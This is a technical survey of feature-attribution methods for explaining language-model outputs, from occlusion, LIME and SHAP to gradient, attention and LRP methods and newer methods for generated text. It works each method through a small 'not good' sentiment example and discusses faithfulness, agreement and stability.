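# Explaining language-model outputs with several feature-attribution methods, and testing the explanations with adversarial inputs

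## What it means to attribute a model's output to its input

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, here a piece of text, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Software usually displays these numbers as a heat map, with darker colour on the words that scored high. Developers use the maps to find out why a model went wrong. Lenders are also interested in attribution, because US law requires them to state the principal reasons for turning down a loan application. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that one US bank has proposed for picking those reasons by attribution score. However, there are dozens of attribution methods, which define contribution differently and can produce very different maps for the same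 output.

Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, present a software library of that name which runs several attribution methods side by side. Their demonstration uses a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts text into negative, neutral and positive, and the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" Most people would read that as a complaint. The classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.92, and three of the methods scored the words like this:

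| Word | SHAP | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. LIME fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs on many copies of the sentence with words missing. The gradient method measures how much the output changes when each word's numerical representation changes slightly.

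SHAP attributes most of the positive prediction to the two "great"s and none of it to "nap". LIME scores "nap" as the main reason for the prediction and the second "great" as the strongest evidence against it. A developer who saw only the SHAP scores would conclude that the classifier reacts to "great" regardless of context, while one who saw only the LIME scores would investigate why the classifier treats "nap" as positive. Attanasio and colleagues prefer SHAP's explanation because deleting the words it scored highest lowered the probability of "positive" by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.01 for LIME.

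### Tokens, logits and the target score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the film example, each word is one token, and so is the exclamation mark. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, puts the vocabulary of the largest 2025 models at 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers that it learned in training, and does all its later arithmetic on those lists. Gradient methods depend on being able to make small changes to the input, such as one per cent, which is easy with the embedding of "nap" but impossible with the word itself.

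A stack of layers then lets each position draw on the ones before it. From the numbers at the last position the model computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats the process, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. A classifier works similarly, but its last step produces only one logit per class, or three in the film example.

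An attribution explains one number, the target score, which someone has to choose. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the logit and the probability of the output token as the common choices. Another is the log-probability, which is convenient for longer answers because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

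Choosing between the logit and the probability can change the sign of a contribution. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, so the first has a probability of 0.73. Adding a word to the prompt raises the logits to 3 and 4, which increases the first token's logit but lowers its probability to 0.27. The added word would therefore get a positive contribution if the analyst attributes the logit and a negative one if the analyst attributes the probability. Whichever score the analyst picks, it is always computed for the original output, even when the input changes. If deleting both "great"s makes the classifier switch to "negative", the target score is still its probability for "positive".

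With that in place, a feature attribution is a map from a model $f$, an input $x$ with parts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and a target score $s$ to one number per part:

$$A(f, x, s) = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$$

The parts are usually tokens, but they can be words or whole sentences. A positive $a_i$ means that part $i$ raised the target score, and a negative one means that it lowered the score, though some methods give only magnitudes. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use nearly the same definition for text generation, with the next token as the target and one score for each token before it. This kind of explanation is limited because the list of scores does not show how the parts worked together or what the layers did in between. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accordingly treat attribution as a narrow problem within explanation, which also includes explaining by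 example, by rule, or by describing what would have changed the outcome.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two. This is a mistake because an attribution can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a classifier labels a review "positive" if it ends in an exclamation mark and "negative" otherwise. Given "A warm, funny film!", an attribution that puts all its weight on "warm" and "funny" is highly plausible but entirely unfaithful. The faithful attribution puts all its weight on the exclamation mark, which would look like an error to most people.

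Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether explanations make users better at their task doesn't test faithfulness either. In their counterexample, an invented system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

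Shanklin and colleagues argue that the one-line definition of faithfulness is incomplete. For instance, it doesn't specify which changed inputs make a fair comparison or how to combine the results. Researchers also can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this problem as unsolved.

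An attribution probably can't be perfectly faithful, because it reduces a very large computation to a short list. A heat map also treats each part of the input as if it contributed independently, which is wrong for a phrase like "not good", where "not" reverses the meaning of "good". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or region of inputs, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

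### Agreement and stability

Two other quantities are much easier to measure. Agreement compares two methods on the same model, input and target score. Stability compares one method with itself, before and after a small change to the input, usually a change that leaves the model's answer alone. With $A$ and $B$ as two methods, $x'$ as the changed input, and $\text{sim}$ as any measure of how alike two lists are (a correlation between rankings, for example):

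$$\text{agreement} = \text{sim}\big(A(f,x,s),\, B(f,x,s)\big)$$

$$\text{stability} = \text{sim}\big(A(f,x,s),\, A(f,x',s)\big)$$

Neither formula has a term for what the model used, so a high value of either does not prove faithfulness. In the toy case, two methods could both rank "warm" first, "funny" second and the exclamation mark last. They would agree perfectly and both be wrong. A method that gives the first word a score of 1 and everything else 0, whatever the model, would be perfectly stable, since its attribution would stay the same if "funny" were replaced with "amusing" or "film" with "movie". It would also be useless, because its scores don't depend on the model.

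Tests of stability have to guard against explanations that score well without describing the model. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) measures sensitivity, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but warns against relying on this measure alone, because a meaningless constant explanation always gets the ideal score of zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds a condition that excludes constant explanations and proves that where a model's output jumps after a tiny change in the input, any remaining explanation that tracks the model must jump too. A faithful method should therefore show some instability.

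Some researchers have used agreement between attribution methods as a test of faithfulness. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights, the numbers a model uses to weigh tokens against each other, make poor explanations, partly because they correlate weakly with other attribution methods. Several later papers then took a rise in agreement as evidence that a new method was more faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) object that without a true ranking to compare against, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are alike. They don't think low agreement shows that a method is unfaithful either, because a ranking of tokens may capture only a narrow slice of what a model does, and several different rankings could be equally faithful.

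Attribution methods can also share errors on real neural networks. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on a network with two halves. The first half selects some of the tokens in a review, and the second predicts a rating from those tokens alone. A dropped token can therefore affect the rating only by influencing which tokens are selected (the network might select "very" only when "good" comes after it). To exclude this influence, the researchers kept only reviews on which the first half selected the same tokens again when given only those tokens. They also required at least one selected token whose removal changed the prediction by more than a set threshold. On the remaining reviews, dropped tokens should contribute nothing, so a method that ranks one above a selected token that meets this threshold has made a definite mistake.

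*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports results from such a test. On ratings of aroma, LIME ranked an irrelevant token first in 14.79% of cases, and L2X, which learns to select a small set of informative tokens, did so in 12.95%. In one review the network had used only the token "gorgeous", but both methods missed this despite their quite different designs. LIME gave the word almost no weight, and L2X left it out of its top five tokens, which included "and" and a comma. These unfaithful explanations were also less plausible than the correct one, and would have made a sensible prediction look silly. Part of LIME's error rate may come from a difference of aim. As Camburu and colleagues point out, LIME describes a model's average behaviour over many altered copies of an input, while their test checks which tokens the model used on the original input.

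### Why people run several methods

That network is a special case. For a large language model, nobody knows the true contributions, so an attribution can't be checked against them, and people try more than one method and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for half an hour each. Twenty-two said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it by emailing explainable-machine-learning groups at three US technology and finance companies, so it represents people already interested in explanations better than it represents data scientists in general.

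Most of the experimental evidence on how these methods behave comes from text classifiers. Zhao and Shan wrote in 2024 that researchers had mostly developed and tested attribution methods on encoder-only models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and, in this use, return a label. They added that nobody knew whether the methods stayed faithful on models that generate text. A classifier needs one attribution per input, but a generated answer of 50 tokens needs 50, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that noise can build up from one step to the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) stresses that every token a generative model writes is an output and then becomes an input, so an attribution of generated text depends on choices that don't arise with a classifier.

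Limited access to a model also makes attribution harder. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) tried to explain ChatGPT's verdicts on 100 sentences from movie reviews, but OpenAI provided neither gradients nor logits. They instead asked the model to write its confidence as a decimal and used that as the target score. This score was crude, and deleting a single word often left it unchanged. LIME needed 183 altered sentences on average, and about 20 minutes, for each explanation. The word scores from LIME, from deleting one word at a time and from ChatGPT itself disagreed strongly but did about equally well on tests of faithfulness. Huang and colleagues suspect that those tests may have been too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones.

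Researchers who want gradients have to use open models, and the ones they use are small. The largest model Zhao and Shan tested has 6.7 billion parameters, and Nguyen used two models with about 7 and 8 billion. Press roughly estimates that the leading models of 2025 have 400 to 800 billion.

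## How the main attribution methods compute their scores

An input of two words is enough to work through most attribution methods by hand. Suppose a sentiment model reads "not good", and the target score is its logit for "positive". Running the model on each combination of the two words gives four scores:

| Words the model reads | Target score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | 2 |
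| "not good" | −2 |

On its own, "good" raises the model's score for "positive" by 2. After "not", it lowers the score by 1, because the model treats "not good" as a clearer complaint than "not" alone. Both comparisons are correct, so whether a method gives "good" a positive or negative attribution depends on which comparisons it uses.

### Methods that delete words

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, deletes one part of the input at a time and records how much the target score drops:

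$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } x_i)$$

Deleting "not" raises the score from −2 to 2, so "not" gets −2 − 2 = −4. Deleting "good" raises it from −2 to −1, so "good" gets −2 − (−1) = −1. The method runs the model once on the original input and once for each part, which means 1,001 runs for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The scores don't have to add up to the parts' combined effect. Here they total −5, although the two words together changed the score by only −2.

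Occlusion misses redundant words. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", and either word alone would produce the same output, deleting just one changes nothing, so both score 0. Deletion can also produce unnatural text, according to *Week 7*, Bau Lab's course notes on attribution. Part of the drop in the model's score may then come from the odd input rather than the missing word.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes many words at once:

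1. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of words deleted. Describe each copy by a list $z$ with a 1 for every word still present and a 0 for every missing one.
2. Run the model on each copy to get its target score $f(z)$.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ controls how quickly it shrinks.
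4. Find the linear formula $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$ that minimizes the weighted squared error $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of word $i$.

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the formula to a fixed number of words, which a preliminary regression selects.

The phrase "not good" has only four possible copies. Suppose the original gets a weight of 1, the two copies with one word missing get 1/2 each, and the empty copy gets 1/10. The best fit then gives "not" a score of −3.4 and "good" a score of −0.4. With equal weights on all four copies, the scores are −2.5 and 0.5. The sign of the score for "good" therefore depends on $\sigma$, a setting that most users leave at its default. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) criticize LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb.

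Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies per explanation. Explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a neural network for images. They point out that a linear formula may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the original input. In the example, the equal-weight formula misses each of the four scores by 0.75. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error and showing it to the user. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty.

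The Shapley value is the game-theory rule behind SHAP. To apply it to text, start with no words, add them one at a time, and note how much the score changes as each word arrives. Then average these changes over every possible order. If "not" comes first, it changes the score by −1, and "good" then changes it by another −1. If "good" comes first, it adds 2, and "not" then changes the score by −4. The averages are −2.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "good". In general, with $N$ as the set of all $n$ parts and $f(S)$ as the score when only the parts in $S$ are present:

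$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by listing three properties that an attribution should have and proving that only Shapley values have all three. First, the scores and the score of the empty input should add up to the model's output. Second, a part that is missing from the input should get zero. Third, if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's attribution should not fall. Occlusion lacks the first property, as the total of −5 shows. But the argument is only as strong as the case for requiring these properties. Someone who wants to know what would happen if "good" disappeared from this sentence needs the occlusion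 score, −1, not an average that includes sentences without "not".

The exact calculation needs the model's score on every subset of the input. That means about a million runs for 20 words, and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, instead samples subsets and fits a linear formula to them, as LIME does, but with these weights for a subset of $k$ parts:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

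The empty input and the full input have infinite weight, so the formula must match the model's output on both exactly. In the example, it must give 0 with no words and −2 with both. The other two copies, "not" alone and "good" alone, have equal weights, and the best fit gives −2.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "good", which are the Shapley values. When an input is too large to run the model on every subset, the fit is an estimate. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that, in tests on two decision trees, regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over a sample of orders.

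SHAP also has to define what it means for part of the input to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a subset as the model's expected output given the parts in it. This is hard to compute, so they approximate it by assuming that the parts are independent of each other, which is a poor assumption for words. In practice, software for text usually deletes the words outside the subset or replaces them with a placeholder, and the choice can change the scores.

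Bau Lab raises another objection to both LIME and SHAP. It cites 2024 research showing that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cannot represent additive functions, and it advises caution with methods that assume additivity. This objection is stronger against LIME than against Shapley values, because LIME relies on a linear formula being a good local description of the model, whereas the Shapley formula is well defined for any function. Shapley values still lose information by being additive, so a reader cannot tell from the scores −2.5 and 0.5 that the two words interact.

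### Gradient methods

A gradient is the rate at which the target score changes as an input number changes, so gradient methods need scores for inputs that lie between the presence and the absence of a word. Let $a$ be the amount of "not" and $b$ the amount of "good", each between 0 and 1. One formula that reproduces all four scores is

$$f(a,b) = -a + 2b - 3ab$$

The last term represents the negation because it is zero unless both words are present. In a real model, each word has an embedding of thousands of such numbers instead of just one. Software computes the rates for all of them in a single backward pass, which works from the output back to the input and takes roughly as long as two ordinary runs.

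At "not good", where $a = b = 1$, the rates are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = -1 - 3b = -4 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = 2 - 3a = -1$$

Saliency, the oldest gradient method, uses only the size of each rate, so "not" gets 4 and "good" gets 1. A real embedding has thousands of rates, which software typically reduces to one score per token by taking the length of the vector they form. Saliency shows which tokens the output is sensitive to, but not whether they raised or lowered the target score.

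Gradient times input keeps the sign by multiplying each input number by its rate and, for an embedding, adding up the products:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Since both input numbers are 1, "not" gets −4 and "good" gets −1, the same scores as in occlusion. The two methods match because $f$ is a straight line in each word when the other is fixed, so its slope gives the exact effect of removing that word. Real models are curved, so the scores no longer match.

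The main weakness of both methods is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a one-input network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the input a score of zero, even though setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen when a language model already gives its answer a probability near 1, because a small change to a decisive word then hardly changes that probability.

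Gradients can also be noisy, in the sense that they differ a lot between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad, a method from image classification, reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over $m$ copies of the input with small random numbers $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothGrad takes $m$ backward passes. In the example, the noise averages out and leaves −4 and −1, because the gradient changes linearly with the inputs. SmoothGrad solves saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach beyond the flat region.

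Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a solution, starts from a baseline $x'$ and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the line runs through the points where $a = b = \alpha$. The rate for "good" is $2 - 3\alpha$, which starts at 2, turns negative two-thirds of the way along, and ends at −1. Its average is 0.5. The rate for "not" is $-1 - 3\alpha$, which averages −2.5. Both averages equal the Shapley values.

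The scores add up to −2, the difference between the model's score for "not good" and its score for the baseline. Integrated Gradients always has this property, known as completeness:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in height. It gives the scores a unit and, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), gives meaning to their size and sign. It also rules out the saturation failure, because the only input in the one-input network must receive the whole change of 1. However, completeness constrains only the total, so scores of −1 and −1 would also satisfy it.

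Integrated Gradients and Shapley agree here because both divide the interaction term, which is −3 at "not good", equally between the two words. They differ on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, describe a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective.

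Integrated Gradients also depends on the model's scores for inputs that aren't text. If the interaction term were $-3ab^2$ instead of $-3ab$, the four scores in the table would stay the same, and so would the occlusion scores and Shapley values. But gradient times input would give both words −4, and Integrated Gradients would give "not" −2 and "good" 0. No experiment with real words could distinguish the two models, because they differ only on inputs between those in the table. Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, which Bau Lab recommends for text, is meant to limit this problem by replacing the straight line with a path that stays closer to the embeddings of actual words.

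The scores also depend on the baseline. Bau Lab lists embeddings of all zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options. Starting the path at $a = b = 0.5$ instead of zero, as a rough equivalent of an average embedding, gives "not" −1.625 and "good" −0.125, which reverses the sign of "good" again. Completeness still holds, but the scores now sum to the change in output from −0.25 to −2.

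Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calls, regardless of input length. DeepLIFT, a related method, needs less computation. It runs the model on the input and on a reference input, compares each internal value between the two runs, and propagates the differences back to the input in one pass. GradientSHAP, another related method, allows several baselines and takes the gradient at random points between them and the input.

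### Methods that follow the computation

A transformer's attention weights look like ready-made attributions. Each layer has several units, called heads, that work in parallel. At every position, each head mixes information from that position and the ones before it according to attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The simplest attention-based attribution averages these weights over all heads and layers, and takes no more computation than an ordinary run of the model.

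Suppose the sentiment model makes its prediction at the position of "good", where the average attention weights are 0.7 for "not" and 0.3 for "good". These weights are the attributions. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that "not" lowered the score. They also leave out the contents of the vectors being weighted. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, note that a large weight on a vector of small numbers contributes little, and that researchers can often change the weights without much effect on the prediction. After the first layer, the position of "good" already contains information from "not", so a later weight on that position is partly a weight on "not".

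Attention rollout corrects for this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\,\tilde{A}^{(\ell-1)}$$

A layer adds its output to its input, so it keeps much of what was already there. Rollout accounts for this before multiplying the matrices, usually by averaging each matrix of attention weights with one that leaves every position unchanged. In the example, this turns the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.35 and 0.65. After two such layers, "not" has 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.58 and "good" has 0.42. Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output, which is slower than rollout. Like attention weights, the scores from both methods have no sign. Both methods also ignore the other half of each layer, a small network that transforms the numbers at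 each position separately.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) accounts for more of the computation. It starts with the target score at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. If a value $j$ in one layer is a sum of terms $x_i w_{ij}$ from the layer before, the basic rule divides its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to those terms, and each $x_i$ then adds up what it receives:

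$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer should add up to the logit being explained (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). An activation function, which applies a nonlinear transformation to a single number, passes its relevance on unchanged.

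LRP needs a separate rule for each type of operation, and different rules give different scores. Suppose a program computes the example score as the sum of −a, 2b and −3ab. For the input "not good", these terms are −1, 2 and −3, and LRP assigns each term a relevance equal to its value. If the rule for products splits relevance equally between the two factors, "not" gets −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 and "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

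Now suppose a second program computes the same function in the form −a + b(2 − 3a). Both terms equal −1. Half of the second term's relevance goes to b, so "good" gets −0.5. LRP divides the other half within the bracket in proportion to 2 and −3, so the constant gets 1 and "not" gets −1.5. With the −1 from the first term, the total for "not" is −2.5, as before, but the score for "good" has changed sign even though the two programs always give the same output.

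Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions should be identical for any two networks that compute the same function, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They regard the failure of LRP and DeepLIFT to meet this requirement as a basic flaw. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all satisfy it. Whether the flaw matters depends on the purpose, since a developer who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its output might want the attribution to reflect the steps the network took.

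Transformers were a difficult case for LRP because attention multiplies values that both depend on the input, and then applies a softmax. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early versions used LRP rules only inside the attention part of each layer. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) developed AttnLRP, which has rules for attention as well. *AttnLRP* puts the cost at about that of a single backward pass. The speed comes from rewriting the procedure as gradient times input with a modified gradient $\widetilde{\nabla}$, a form that *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also uses:

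$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f$$

Here $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. Sarpong and Commey list a standard LRP rule as equivalent to plain gradient times input on ReLU networks without added constants, so no modification is necessary for this simple class of networks.

AttnLRP needs so little computation that it works on long inputs. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to language-model failures on standard benchmarks, including AI-agent tasks whose inputs averaged 12,374 tokens. Occlusion would have needed more than 12,000 runs for an input of that length. Their target score was the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a correct alternative, so the attribution explains why the model preferred the wrong token. They lacked the computing power to test models with more than about 8 billion parameters.

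AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, so its scores may not add up exactly to the target score. *Revisiting LRP* points out that LRP methods for transformers also ignore positional encoding, the information about each token's position in the text, and so lose the relevance due to word order.

### Methods for generated text

Attributing an answer of several sentences is difficult in practice because the input is often long, for instance a question followed by several articles, and the output is a text instead of a single class. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) handles the long input by scoring whole sentences of the context, and handles the text output by basing the target score on the probability of the complete answer. If a user selects one statement in the answer, ContextCite instead uses the probability of that statement given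 everything the model wrote before it.

ContextCite removes a random selection of about half the sentences and computes the probability $p$ that the model then gives its original answer. It repeats this with other random selections and converts each $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suits a linear formula better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving all selections equal weight, unlike LIME. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. If "not" and "good" were the two sentences and the example scores were the converted probabilities, the coefficients would be −2.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "good".

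The last step is a penalty, LASSO, that shrinks coefficients and sets the smallest to zero. It would pull both numbers in the example towards zero and might remove "good" altogether. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences matter for a given statement, and the penalty lets ContextCite find them with a small number of runs. In one case, they used 32 runs to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, for which occlusion would have needed 99 runs.

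Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish ContextCite from citation, which points to a passage that supports a statement. ContextCite is meant to find the passages that caused the model to write the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage supports the statement, but ContextCite should still find the misread sentence. If the model answered from what it learned in training, no sentence should get a high score. Pramanik and colleagues object that the linear formula handles redundant sentences poorly and that sentence scores are too coarse for studying single tokens.

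MExGen, from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first scores paragraphs or sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases and words. This saves model runs and keeps the result readable. At each level it can use occlusion, a version of Shapley values restricted to neighbouring parts, or C-LIME, a form of LIME that needs fewer runs, only about five to ten per part. C-LIME deletes only a few parts at a time to stay close to the original text. If it deleted at most one word at a time from "not good", it would reproduce the occlusion scores of −4 and −1. Allowing it to delete both words would move the scores towards −2.5 and 0.5.

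Removing text makes the input look unnatural, and some methods replace it instead. ReAGent, by Zhao and Shan, explains one generated token at a time:

1. Start with random scores for all tokens in the input.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained to fill gaps, predicts in their place.
3. Measure $\Delta p$, the drop in the probability of the token under explanation.
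4. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running score of every replaced token, and subtract it from the score of every other token.
5. Repeat until the least important 70% of the tokens can be replaced and the original output token still ranks among the model's top three. A softmax then turns the running scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

For example, if a replacement lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, each replaced token's score rises by 0.85 and every other token's score falls by the same amount. One round doesn't show which of the replaced tokens caused the drop, but the important ones should accumulate higher scores over many random selections.

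In the example, suppose the logit for "negative" stays at 0, so the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.88. Assume that replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it. Starting from equal scores, one round for each word would give "not" 0.97 and "good" 0.03 as reasons for the negative verdict. ReAGent can show that a token counted against the output only by giving it a score close to zero. Its scores also depend on which replacements RoBERTa chooses, such as "bad" or "great" for "good".

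*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the words' embeddings without changing the words themselves. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that doesn't change the model's prediction. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to one token at a time and uses the drop in the prediction's probability as that token's score. Limiting the noise this way is meant to keep the altered inputs similar to those the model was trained on.

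HETA combines three quantities for each input token $i$:

$$a_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a version of attention rollout that also accounts for the size of the vectors that attention transfers. $S_i$ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the embedding of token $i$ changes. Pramanik and colleagues include curvature because a gradient can be zero even when a larger change would affect the output. $I_i$ measures how much masking token $i$ changes the model's probabilities for the next token. The user sets the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

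The example casts some doubt on the curvature term, because its formula uses only the curvature within a single token's embedding and leaves out how a change to one token alters the gradient of another. In $-a + 2b - 3ab$, all the curvature is between the two words, so $S_i$ is zero for both. (HETA's target is a log-probability, so the softmax adds some curvature, but the formula still omits the part between words.) Curvature doesn't necessarily help with flat regions either. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate with the function $\log(1+e^z)$, but at $z = -5$ its slope is only 0.0067 and its curvature is slightly smaller. The masking term has neither problem. With the same probabilities as before, it is 1.52 for "not" and 0.07 for "good". HETA also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a masked run and several extra gradient computations for every token.

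Jacobian Scopes, by Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, cost only one backward pass. They start from the model's final hidden state $y$, the list of numbers from which it computes all its logits. A matrix $J_t$, the Jacobian, describes how small changes to the embedding of token $t$ change $y$. The score of a token is the strength of its effect on $y$ in a chosen direction $v$:

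$$a_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

The choice of $v$ determines what the attribution explains. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one word, which makes it the same as saliency and gives 4 and 1 for "not good". On Llama-3.2, a small open model from Meta, it traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ most affects the probabilities of all words together. It suits tasks such as translation, where several next words may be equally acceptable and no single word's logit is very informative. Temperature Scope explains how confident the model is. It uses the length of $y$, which controls how strongly the probabilities concentrate on a few words. All three give unsigned scores and describe only very small changes to the input, so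 saturation remains a problem.

### What each method needs from the model

A company's interface to its model usually returns text and sometimes probabilities, so it doesn't support any method that uses gradients, attention weights or embeddings. The table lists the minimum access each method needs, the computation it takes for an input of $n$ parts, and its scores for "not good".

| Method | Minimum access | Cost | "not" | "good" |
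|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | text | $n+1$ runs | −4 | −1 |
| LIME | text | often thousands of runs | −3.4 or −2.5 | −0.4 or 0.5 |
| Shapley values | text | $2^n$ runs, fewer with KernelSHAP | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| ContextCite | probabilities | 32 runs for 98 sentences in one case | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| ReAGent | probabilities | two runs per round | 0.97 | 0.03 |
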